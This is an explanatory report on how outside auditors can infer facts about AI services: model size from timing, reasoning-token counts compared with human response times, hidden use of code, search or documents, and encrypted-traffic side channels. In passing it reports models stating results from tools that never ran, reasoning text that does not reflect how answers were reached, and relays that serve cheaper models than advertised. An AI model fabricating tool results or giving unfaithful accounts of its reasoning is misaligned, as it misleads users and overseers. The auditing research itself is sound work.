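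An error in the width also affects the other two estimates. If the estimated width is 20% too low, the response-time formula gives an estimate of the number of layers that is 25% too high. The two errors partly cancel in the main term of the parameter formula, which comes out 20% too low (1.25 × 0.8² = 0.8).

Estimating the width took a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. The researchers allowed only 10 million tokens for timing, and found that using more did little to improve the estimates for larger models.

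NightVision's timing formula may also be wrong for some commercial models. It assumes that reading time grows with the square of the prompt length, but the delays Epoch AI measured for Claude Sonnet 5 rose in nearly a straight line. Even among the open models, the Qwen3.5 family needed a different value of β from the others. β also depends on the hardware, so if a provider's servers are twice as fast as the auditor assumes, the estimate will be half the true number of layers. Ellis and colleagues propose a correction based on timing other models on the same platform, but they have not tested the timing method across varied commercial services.

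## Reasoning length in AI models compared with human response times

A faster server shortens a model's response time without changing how the model works through a problem. Researchers therefore compare the number of reasoning tokens a model writes with the number of seconds a person takes. In November 2025, a group at MIT reported that the two rise and fall together across many kinds of problem. Three published letters soon disputed what this meant, and several experiments in 2026 have tested it further.

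### Tokens instead of seconds

MIT News' *The cost of thinking* says the group counted tokens instead of measuring processing time because processing time depends more on a computer's hardware than on how much work a model does on a problem. Generating 600 reasoning tokens takes about twice as much work as generating 300, however fast the server is.

Token counts are hard to compare across models because models differ in their tokenisers and phrasing. Researchers usually study one model at a time and test whether it writes more on problems that take people longer. They take logarithms of both measures, so that a doubling counts equally anywhere on the scale, and calculate the correlation. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship.

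### Seven tasks, two correlations

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared people mainly with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. The seven tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about everyday situations, and ARC puzzles. An ARC puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid.

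*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between token counts and human response times averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across tasks. Correlations for single tasks ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, according to *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026).

The lower correlation, 0.57, is more informative. It measures whether the syllogisms that take people longer also get more tokens from models, and it corresponds to about a third of the variation. The higher correlation rests on only seven task averages. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, its true value could be between about 0.80 and nearly 1. It is also less surprising, because people took the least time and models used the fewest tokens on arithmetic, and both figures were highest for ARC puzzles. Almost any solver needs more work to transform a grid than to add two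 small numbers.

### Is the length just a habit?

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that nobody had tested whether the reasoning tokens mattered. They gave six of the tasks to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at several levels of reasoning effort, including one with no written reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. In a sample of 12 arithmetic problems, the model also wrote about as much for single-digit numbers as for double-digit numbers, although people took longer with double-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that training data pairs harder problems with longer worked solutions, and that models just reproduce this pattern.

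De Varda and colleagues replied that a model's written reasoning, called a trace, is linked to accuracy and reflects the main dimensions of a problem's complexity. Hu and Wang cite this reply and treat long traces for sums like 2 + 2 as a floor effect, in which length follows complexity only above some minimum.

The accuracy result shows that the model could often answer correctly without its written reasoning, but the length of that reasoning may still be related to difficulty. A pupil who can do sums mentally may still write out the working when a teacher asks for it, and will write more for a longer sum.

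Hu and Wang tested GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on six tasks, leaving out ARC, at low, medium and high effort. They first checked whether the effort setting changed the token count. On arithmetic it had almost no effect, since the average token count at high effort was about 1.0 times the count at low effort. Token counts changed more on other tasks, but still little compared with the differences between tasks. The correlations with human times also changed little, and across tasks they were 0.89 at all three effort levels.

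Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting acts as an upper limit, while training determines how many tokens each problem gets. That is plausible, but the stable correlations are weak support for it. If the setting barely changes the token counts, it can't change their correlation with anything else much, and Hu and Wang warn that a null result would be uninformative in that case. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, because the data were only a little over twice as probable if effort made no difference as if it did. The same doubt applies to the low, medium and high settings used by Vankov and colleagues, though removing the reasoning altogether was a more drastic change.

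Hu and Wang found better evidence in the arithmetic itself. They compared subtraction with addition, sums that need a carry with sums that don't, problems with three numbers with problems with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers. With two models and two formats (digits and words), that made 16 comparisons at each effort level. The models used more tokens on the harder version in all 16 comparisons at low and medium effort and in 15 at high effort. Because the counts changed so little between levels, these 48 comparisons are closer to 16 independent tests.

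Carrying slowed people reliably when the numbers were written in digits but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B likewise wrote significantly more when problems in digits required carrying, at every effort level. A general habit of writing at length would not produce such a specific pattern. But a model could have learned that worked solutions with carries are longer, so a narrower habit could still explain the result.

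Developers often make a small reasoning model by distillation, training it to copy the written reasoning of a larger one. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports an average correlation between reasoning length and human response times of 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.34 for models trained purely by distillation. Copying long solutions therefore seems to produce some of the match with people but not all of it. DeepSeek-R1's training included reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a demonstration to copy.

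### Making a choice harder on purpose

Unlike most of these comparisons, Davidson's set the difficulty in advance, on a task with no correct answer. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. The choice was easy if one post contained a racist slur and the other contained none. If both contained the same slur, people had to decide based on other details, such as the topic or the replies.

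When the slurs were the same, people took 31% longer, and six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. The posts were similar in length, so extra reading can't explain the increase, and because Davidson controlled the wording, the slurs must have caused it. Davidson accepts that models may have learned a general tendency to write more about close comparisons, but the count would still show which comparisons were close.

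In the same data, the correlation between a person's time and a model's token count was only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, but it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over all the pairs with the same combination of slurs. One token count therefore reveals little, so an auditor who wants to know which kinds of question are hard for a service should average over many questions of each kind.

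Changing the effort setting is a less dependable experiment than changing the question, because its effect varies widely between models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that for GPT-5, in contrast to GPT-OSS, moving from minimal to low effort raised the cost of reasoning by a factor of nearly 30 in one task, and moving to medium raised it by a factor of about 100. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) therefore measures the tokens that models use instead of relying on the requested effort level, a precaution that also matters to customers who pay for a higher level.

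### Does the answer depend on the text?

A second letter, by Y. Hu, questioned whether the reasoning text has much to do with the model's computation. As Hu and Wang summarise the argument, reasoning tokens may be "performative scaffolding", which influences what the model writes next without faithfully representing how it reaches an answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace need not be faithful for its length to reflect how demanding a problem is. People's spoken accounts of their thinking aren't a faithful record of it either.

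The reply works for the limited claim about how much computation a problem takes, but an auditor who accepts it can no longer infer the model's strategy from its reasoning text.

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* gives reasons to share Hu's concern, based on the internal activity of two large open models, one of them a version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used a probe, a tool that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activity, and compared the prediction with what the model had written so far. The two often disagreed, especially early in the reasoning on easier tasks, when the probe could already detect the answer but the text still read like deliberation. However, written turning points such as "Wait" did seem to occur in responses where the model was actually uncertain.

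On an easy question, then, the model may produce many of its tokens after it has effectively settled on its answer. The number of tokens could still depend on the question, which is all the MIT result requires, but even this dependence may be unreliable. *Performative Thinking?* trained models from scratch on step-by-step solutions and found that the correlation between trace length and problem complexity was brittle.

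### Two systems with the same hard problems

In the third letter, Marin Dujmović argued that the match doesn't show a shared mechanism. The dispute over Sternberg's memory experiments involved the same problem of mimicry. Dujmović gave the analogy of a bird and a car, whose travel times might well correlate across journeys even though they move in different ways.

A little arithmetic shows how far such a correlation could go. Suppose that problems differ in the number of steps they require, and that this number correlates at 0.75 with human times and at 0.75 with a model's token counts. If people and the model have nothing else in common, their times and counts will correlate at

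0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56

This is almost exactly the average that de Varda and colleagues found within tasks. In their reply to Dujmović, they largely accept the point. They describe the match as a regularity worth explaining and attribute it to how each system adapts its effort to the task, not to a shared algorithm.

People and models that share only a ranking of problems may still behave differently on any one problem. Wang (2026) looked for such a difference in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Wang reused the MIT group's public data on three tasks and six open reasoning models. Each entry below compares the length of successful attempts with that of failed ones, in seconds for people and tokens for models.

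| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On ARC puzzles, people who solved a problem usually spent more time on it than people who failed. Some who failed seem to have stopped early. The median number of edits to the grid was 16 in the quickest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter. Models tended to write more when they failed, and their reasoning traces from failed attempts contained more hedges such as "hmm" and "actually", even after Wang adjusted for length.

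On relational reasoning, unlike the other tasks, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for models as well as people. But each model made only five to eight mistakes on that task, and the result depends on the method of analysis. When Wang fitted people and models together, the much larger number of human attempts dominated the estimate of each problem's difficulty, and the models' failed attempts came out longer, as they had on the other tasks.

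Each model made only one recorded attempt at each problem, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. It can't show that a given model writes more on the runs where it fails. Other papers report similar patterns, however. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* reports that, once a model has had reasoning training, trace length is a useful sign of its confidence, even after adjusting for difficulty. *How AI agents search* found that search agents' correct answers mostly came with shorter traces, though the effects were small and some agents didn't show them.

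A long trace can come from a hard question or from an attempt that is going wrong. An auditor who compares token counts between two services without first separating right answers from wrong ones would mix up the two causes. The intuition from human exams that a quick wrong answer suggests someone gave up may also mislead.

### Stories and invented words

A problem's wording can reveal how hard it is. For example, a model that has seen many syllogisms may have learned which forms need long solutions, and could write more for those without searching any harder. Arthur (2026) tried to avoid this in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* by using short stories. Each item gave the beginning and end of a story, and 120 people chose which of two events better explained what had happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance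 fair and ends with "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The right choice is that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

Each person saw 40 of the 160 items. People took longer on longer items, with a correlation of 0.67, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. For seven reasoning models, the remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. Some of the mismatch was noise from single runs. When Arthur averaged 25 replies per item from GPT-OSS-20B, using the developer's recommended randomness setting, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

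Arthur also tested DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning stage, by asking it to think step by step. Its correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much of the match in this task depends on reasoning training.

People and models also made similar mistakes. Human accuracy was 82.5% on the stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence against memorised answers, because a model that had memorised the public dataset should have scored near 100%. The shared mistakes are weak evidence of human-like reasoning, because there were only two options, so two solvers who miss the same question always choose the same wrong answer. People did no better than chance on the stories that R1 missed, which suggests that some of those stories were ambiguous or had a doubtful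 official answer.

The match largely disappears on a task that depends on the sound and spelling of words. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) used choices that Italian speakers made about invented words, such as whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" is closer in meaning to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). On these invented words, the five models agreed with individual people between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, and only one result was reliably better than the 50% expected by chance. A much simpler program that represents words by their letter sequences agreed 66.3% of the time. The models did somewhat better when the options were real words, with agreement of up to 59.7%.

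Two of the five models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models. The number of tokens they wrote had no consistent relation to how difficult people found the choices. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokenisers may be partly responsible, because they can split an invented word into pieces that hide the cues an Italian reader would notice. Human difficulty is a poor predictor of a model's token count when people and the model use different information.

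Counts can also stop rising when a problem becomes too hard. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites work by Shojaee and others in which reasoning effort collapsed on difficult problems. A low count can therefore come from either an easy problem or a very hard one, so an auditor should check accuracy before calling a problem easy.

### Computation that leaves no written trace

A model also computes while it reads the prompt and produces each token, and the token count doesn't measure that work. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested how much reasoning a model can do in a single pass, using questions about birth years. Every model was at least 99.1% accurate when it needed only one fact to complete a sentence such as "[Name] was born in the year of". A harder version ended with the same words, but the model had to identify another person first, whom the prompt did not ask it to name.

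Most models scored close to random guessing on the harder version. Only the largest Transformers in the study, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. The leading commercial models are far larger and may do better.

Models can still do well on other tasks with single-pass computation. GPT-OSS-120B lost little accuracy on five of six tasks when Vankov and colleagues removed its reasoning, even though people needed time to work through the same problems. A reply without reasoning tokens therefore does not prove that the model recalled the answer.

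A model can also do computation that its written tokens don't show. Arthur cites a 2024 experiment by Pfau and others in which meaningless filler tokens could replace a written chain of reasoning on some tasks. Each extra token lets the model do more computation, even if the token carries no information. Hu could therefore be right about the text even if its length still matters.

Traces with the same number of tokens may not contain the same amount of reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can take two logical steps for each one it writes could in principle reason twice as deeply in a trace of the same length. If a new version of a service writes half as many tokens on the same questions, it may have memorised some of the answers or it may do more work per token, and the token count alone can't distinguish the two.

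Some newer models are meant to reason without writing out their reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that work in continuous "thought tokens", which are lists of numbers instead of words, or that repeatedly refine their internal state before answering. Such a model could do a lot of computation while producing a short trace. Response time would then be a better measure of that computation than trace length, but it would also be affected by queues and hardware, which counting tokens was supposed to avoid.

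### From difficulty to strategy

Token counts averaged over enough questions are good evidence of which kinds of problem a model treats as difficult, at least in arithmetic, logic and everyday judgement. With well-chosen questions, they can also help distinguish some strategies. For example, 47 + 38 requires a carry and 42 + 36 doesn't, but both are equally easy to copy into a calculator. If a service consistently writes more reasoning tokens for sums like the first, it is probably working on them in text, though it might also be using a calculator and checking the result in text. The auditor also has to trust the provider's token count.

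Whether the written reasoning helped to produce the answer is a causal question, and an auditor can answer it only by changing the amount of reasoning. Wang proposes assigning token budgets at random to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem, and asking for a final answer when the budget runs out. The quantity to estimate is

P(correct | do(budget = b), model, problem)

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the budget instead of observing how much the model happened to write. This matters because models often write longer traces when they fail. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of runs with a budget of 100 tokens, 60% with 500 and 85% with 2,000. The extra reasoning helps, even if the failed runs at the largest budget are the longest. An auditor who only observed the runs at that budget might conclude that reasoning does harm.

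If the model instead solves the problem 85% of the time at every budget, it doesn't need the written steps. It could be recalling the answer or computing it in a single pass, and testing it on newly written problems of the same kind would help distinguish the two. Whichever result appears, the auditor has to confirm that the budgets changed the number of tokens used. Many services offer only a few effort levels, and if those change the token count as little as they did for GPT-OSS, the results can't show whether the model needs the written steps.

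Even a successful budget experiment wouldn't show when the model settled on an answer during an ordinary run, or whether its method resembles a person's. Finding out when it settled takes an internal check like Goodfire's, which requires access to the model's activity. Comparing its method with a person's takes more than a probe, because a probe that detects the answer halfway through the reasoning doesn't reveal how the model found it.

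## Detecting hidden use of code, search and documents

A model that passes a problem to a calculator, or reads the answer on a web page, may need few reasoning tokens however hard the problem is. If the service hides its tool records, an auditor has to infer any tool use from the answers and their timing. Chess organisers have the same problem with players who secretly consult a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human. An engine can run on a phone, and a player who uses one may leave no evidence except the moves and the time spent on them.

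### Counting engine moves

The International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses a two-stage method developed by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. A quick screening test counts how often a player chooses the move the engine ranks first (Regan, 2025, *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*). A player rated 2100, a strong amateur, does so on about 50% of moves. The expected rate rises only from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800, the level of the world's best.

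The full test looks at each position separately. It estimates the probability r that a player of this rating would find the engine's move there. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, give the formula that compares these predictions with the player's record:

z = (number of matches − sum of r) / √(sum of r(1 − r))

The numerator is the number of extra matches, and the denominator is how much that number normally varies by chance. Moves within a game are not quite independent, so Regan lowers the result by 10–15%.

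Suppose a player rated 2100 matches the engine on 70 moves out of 100. Such players usually match 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so z = 4, which would occur by chance about once in 31,574 results. But perhaps 40 of the positions had an obvious best move, which such a player finds 95% of the time, and the player had a 50% chance of matching the engine in each of the other 60. The expected number of matches is then 38 + 30 = 68, and z is only 0.5.

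Something similar happened to the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. According to ChessBase, his accusers found that more than 80% of his moves in one disputed game matched those of the best engine of the time. Regan confirmed the figure but showed that many of the moves were forced. Without them, his rate of agreement with the engine was quite normal.

Online platforms also record how long each move takes. Chess.com's *Hans Niemann Report* (2022) lists among its methods a comparison of the time spent on moves with their difficulty. People usually think longer about a difficult move than an obvious recapture, but someone copying an engine may spend about the same time on both. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, combines two independent z-scores by adding them and dividing by √2, so 3.5 for move quality and 3.5 for behaviour give 4.95. But a player in good form may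 be both quick and accurate, so the two scores may not be independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the combined score falls to 4.0.

### Why a rare result is not proof

Among 31,574 honest players, we should expect one to reach a z-score of 4 by luck. The odds that a player with that score cheated are lower than 31,574 to 1, because most players are honest. Regan estimates that about one player in 5,000 cheats in person and one in 50 online. The table compares the one expected false alarm with the number of cheats in a group of the same size.

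| Setting | Cheats in the group | Odds of guilt if all cheats reach z = 4 | Odds if a tenth do |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 6.3 | 6 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Online | 631 | 631 to 1 | 63 to 1 |

Regan argues that the odds stay about the same when the test catches only a tenth of cheats, because a brilliant honest player also becomes less likely to reach the threshold of z = 4. This is wrong if the z-scores are well calibrated, because honest players then reach that threshold at the same rate however many cheats the test misses. An in-person accusation based on z = 4 alone could therefore be wrong more often than right.

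Organisers also screen many players. FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 results a year, so about three should reach z = 4, or four standard deviations above expectation, by luck. In 2023 Regan's screening test put one player at z = 5. The player was rated in the 1400s and had scored only 4 points out of 9. Regan thinks statistics alone might support a judgment at roughly z = 5. When there is other evidence, such as a phone in a player's pocket, he regards z = 2.5 as the minimum for strong support.

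Critics have objected that the method will flag talented young players as cheaters because their ratings lag behind their strength. Regan himself, in his youth, tied for the third-highest rate of matching an engine's moves in the whole series of Lone Pine tournaments, which ended long before engines could have helped him. An auditor of AI services can make the same mistake by judging a new model against the unaided accuracy of an older one, since the improvement might come from a better model rather than from hidden code.

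The best-known dispute shows how important evidence from outside the games is. Chess.com concluded in 2022 that the American grandmaster Hans Niemann had likely cheated in more than 100 online games. Niemann had publicly admitted to some online cheating at ages 12 and 16 but denied cheating on this scale, and Time reports that he sued for $100 million. The parties settled in 2023. Doggers recounts in *Chess.com* that the company called his in-person results "statistically extraordinary" but found no clear evidence that he had cheated in those games.

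### Help on only the hardest moves

A careful cheat can use an engine on only some moves. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites evidence that a little well-timed help can have a disproportionate effect on results. Counting matches with the engine's moves across all positions can miss this kind of cheating. Suppose we expect a player to find the engine's move in 80% of 50 easy positions and 20% of 50 hard ones, for a total of 50 matches. If the player instead finds it in 25 of each, the total is still 50 and z is zero. Counting only the hard positions gives 25 matches against an expected 10, and z = 5.3.

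Turk and Polson propose a measure that depends on the order of the moves. If q is the quality of a move and c the difficulty of a position, they calculate

A = ½ × sum of q(now) × [c(previous) − c(next)]

A is large when good moves tend to come just after hard positions. In simulations, the test almost never detected subtle help within 60 games. It detected moderate help in 46% of matches and blatant help in 98%, typically after 14 games.

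These results depend on how the researchers simulated cheating. Their simulated cheats play better on the move after a difficult position, but a real cheat would presumably want help with the difficult position itself. If the positions before and after it are equally easy, the term in brackets is zero, and a brilliant move in the difficult position adds nothing to A. Splitting the moves by difficulty is simpler and would detect this kind of cheating. The same applies to AI services, because a model may call a tool only for hard questions.

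Turk and Polson's way of accumulating evidence is more directly useful to auditors. They start with a score of 1 and multiply it after each game. A game so unusual that an honest player would produce one like it 1% of the time multiplies the score by about 4.5, while an ordinary game multiplies it by about 0.6. The factors average no more than 1 for honest players, so the chance that an honest player's score reaches 100 at any point is at most 1%. An auditor could therefore check a service every day and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, whereas repeated checks with an ordinary 1% test would eventually produce a false alarm.

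### Signs of code

Programs that don't use AI can behave like programs that do. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to find AI agents running on office computers without approval. They compared synthetic agents with "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to a service that doesn't use AI. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs. An outside auditor usually can't identify the services a model contacts, so they have to weigh each sign of tool use against other explanations.

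The main sign of hidden code use is accuracy that barely falls as problems grow, as when Google's researchers let Gemini 2.5 Pro run programs on long sums. Careful written reasoning can produce the same pattern. Multiplication can distinguish the two better than addition because the work grows faster as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 single-digit products, and Karatsuba's method, a well-known shortcut, still takes about 1,500. At one product per token and 100 tokens per second, the shortcut would take 15 seconds. A service that regularly gives the exact answer in 3 seconds is probably running code, unless its hardware is much faster or the model can work out many products per token.

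Running code can also introduce distinctive errors. Python stores decimals in binary and gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, which nobody doing the sum by hand would write. A model might recall this famous example from training, so less familiar decimals with equally predictable rounding errors make a better test. An answer without such an error is weak evidence that the model didn't run code, because it can round the program's result before replying.

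### Signs of web search

If a model correctly states facts from after its training cutoff (the date of its latest training data), that suggests it searched the web. But the developer may have updated the model since announcing the cutoff, or may include recent news in the hidden instructions that accompany each request.

Some events are also easy to predict. If favourites win 80% of matches, a model that always names the favourite has an 11% chance of getting ten winners in a row (0.8^10). Exact scores are far better evidence. Even with a 10% chance of guessing each score, the model would get ten right only once in 10 billion attempts.

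Answers about very recent events are unlikely to come from training. If a model correctly gives last night's scores, they almost certainly came from outside the model, although the service might have supplied a live table of results without running a search. The auditor can also publish an invented fact on a new web page and then ask about it. If the model reports the fact, the service must have obtained the page or a copy. The website's log may show the visit, but if a search engine supplied a stored copy, there would be no visit at the time of the question.

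A wrong or outdated answer doesn't rule out access to search. The model may have answered without searching, or it may have found an old page.

### Signs of retrieved documents

Copied mistakes can be a sign that a model retrieved a document. Suppose a manufacturer's manual tells readers to tighten a bolt to 54 newton-metres when the correct figure is 45, and the company's support chatbot also says 54. The chatbot probably got the number from the manual, but it may have recalled the manual from training instead of reading it just before answering. Other manuals may also contain the same error.

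A revision of the manual can help show whether the chatbot is reading the document or recalling it. If the manufacturer corrects the figure from 54 to 45 on Monday and the chatbot gives 45 on Tuesday, it is probably reading the document. If it still gives 54, the model may be recalling the old version, or the service may not have updated its own copy.

Correct documents are harder to test, because a model that ignores them may give the same answer as one that reads them. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RePCS*, address this by running a model twice on each question, once with the retrieved text and once without. They don't just compare the two answers. They compare the probabilities that the model gives to every possible token, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

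Z = sum of P(with text) × log[P(with text) / P(without text)]

If the text makes no difference, Z is zero. In the bolt example, suppose the model can answer only 54 or 45. If the manual raises the probability of 54 from 20% to 90%, Z is 1.15. If the manual raises it only from 85% to 90%, Z is 0.01. RePCS flags low values as signs that the model is relying on memory.

Le and colleagues tested RePCS on 10,000 questions about wireless networks. Half required new data, and the other half had answers in an existing database, which stood in for memorised material. RePCS gave a randomly chosen memorised question a lower Z than a randomly chosen new one 91.8% of the time. But at a threshold that caught 95% of the memorised questions, it also flagged 35.8% of the new ones. If a service relied on memory for one answer in ten, about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong.

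The labels are also weak ground truth. The fact that an answer is in the database doesn't prove that the model had memorised it. A low Z doesn't prove recall either, because the retrieved text may have been irrelevant and the model may have guessed.

Le and colleagues call RePCS a black-box method because it doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need the full set of token probabilities and runs of the same model with and without the retrieved passages. A finished service typically returns only text and does its own retrieval, so most outside auditors can't get those probabilities or control which passages the model receives. They can still attach a document, ask the same question many times with and without it, and compare how often each answer appears. That shows whether the model uses documents it receives, but not whether the service secretly fetched one for an ordinary question.

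### What encrypted traffic reveals

Tools can also affect the timing within a reply. Studies of encrypted traffic help measure how much information this timing carries, because the researchers know which model and task produced each recording. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. An auditor can read the replies to their own questions, so they don't need to infer the content from the traffic.

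Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, published such a benchmark in September. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open models 100 times and also recorded teams of AI agents working on shared tasks. A program trained on labelled recordings then tried to identify the model, the type of prompt or the type of team task. The paper's abstract gives higher accuracies than its detailed results:

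| What the program identified | Guessing | Abstract | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models replied | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of 6 types of prompt it received | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Which of 10 types of task a team of agents did | 10% | Up to 90.7% | Up to 86.0% |

The two parts of the paper also give different numbers of agent recordings, 2,838 and 3,970, so they may describe different versions of the data. Both sets of accuracies are far above what guessing would achieve.

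The program identified the model 94.2% of the time using only bursts, which are runs of packets travelling in the same direction. It was correct 66.5% of the time using only timing features, and 30.2% of the time using only the total amount of data in each direction. It most often confused requests to write code with mathematics problems, perhaps because both produce long answers with many steps.

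For agent teams, the traffic also reflects how much tool activity takes place between messages to the model. Without packet or burst sizes, the program still identified the task 54.0% or 58.7% of the time, depending on how the agents were organised. With all the features, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained it on one form of organisation and tested it on another, so calibration can go out of date for agent services too.

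The setting was also favourable because the researchers ran all the models on their own server, and the program only had to choose from a list that always included the right answer. It still identified the model 92.2% of the time when the list was lengthened to 20 models. Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, studied 28 commercially available models. They trained programs to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 questions on other subjects. For 17 of the models, the best program scored more than 97% on a scale where 100% means ranking every conversation about money laundering above all the others.

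They also measured three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Padding, which adds filler of random length to each message, reduced the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Batching, which sends several tokens together, reduced the score from 98.2% to 94.8% with groups of five. Injecting fake packets reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3% but usually doubles or triples the traffic. For most of the other models they tried, batches of five removed most of the risk. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem. Pouryousef and colleagues discussed padding and batching but did not test them.

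Of these defences, padding disguises the size of each message but leaves the pauses that an auditor could use to detect tools. Batching could hide the shorter pauses. At 100 tokens per second, batches of five arrive every 50 milliseconds, which could hide a program that runs for 28 milliseconds but not a web search that takes more than a second.

False alarms are a problem here, as they are in chess. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that for many models an observer could identify 5–20% of target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the target topic. They acknowledge that this extrapolates from their test data. Even if none of the 11,716 other questions had caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 3,900, which would produce roughly 25 false alarms for every correct detection.

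Neither experiment tested whether a particular answer had used a tool. An earlier system, AgentPrint, comes closer. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, it identifies agents and their activities from encrypted traffic. To detect tool use behind single answers, an auditor would need recordings labelled with the service's own tool records, and error rates measured on questions outside the training data.

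### Asking the model

Models sometimes report results from tools that never ran, so asking a model which tools it used can mislead, although it is much easier than inferring tool use from errors and response times. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave 13 models simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather and booking appointments. In 38.5% of its runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported a tool's result when no tool had run. The rate was 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model, and 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B. These are low estimates, because Gurram's rule for detecting such cases missed about a third of those that another AI model identified.

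The test setup caused much of the problem. A model was supposed to request a tool, wait for the result and then answer. If it wrote the request and a final answer together, the software accepted the answer and never ran the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model used no tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this setup, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. The rates therefore depend on both the model and the software around it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

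Simulated tools don't seem to be the main cause of the invented results. In a smaller test, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks both ways, and invented results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

Invented tool results can look convincing. On one set of tasks, a simple text comparison marked 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers as correct because they mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram checked the tool calls and the values they should have returned, only 5.6% passed. An auditor who controls a tool can make a similar check by having it return a random code. A model can say it used the tool without having done so, but to report the right code it must have received it from somewhere.

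The opposite error, using a tool without mentioning it, is harder to measure because detecting it requires a complete log of tool use. People do hide their tool use. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% said they had avoided revealing when they used AI at work.

The evidence about models is less direct. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) tested how often one leading model accepted a false claim from another AI system. The model did so in 4.2% of answers when it could verify claims fully, and in 54.2% when Liu restricted verification and the claim arrived before the model had answered. But an objective check found that the number of tool calls didn't meet the experiment's condition, so Liu treats all the results as exploratory. The failed check shows that even an experimenter can't assume a model used its tools as planned, though it doesn't show that the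 model concealed any calls. Liu intends to repeat the experiment with software that enforces the limit on calls.

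## Auditing resold AI services that may falsify their timings

Strategies are harder to infer when a relay passes requests and replies between the auditor and the model, because the relay can change the model, the settings, the text, the token counts and the delay.

A relay can delay its answers, match a target response time to within a few percent, and pass requests to a cheaper model, and it may make money by doing so. The people in Sternberg's experiments could have answered slowly on purpose, but they had no reason to, and they could hardly have timed their answers that precisely. They also couldn't have had someone else take the test for them.

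### Why a relay might change a request

In March 2026, a million input tokens cost $5 on Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.05 on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, according to *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). A relay that charges for Opus but serves Qwen keeps nearly the whole price. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that a fingerprinting test matched the answers of a service sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, another small open model.

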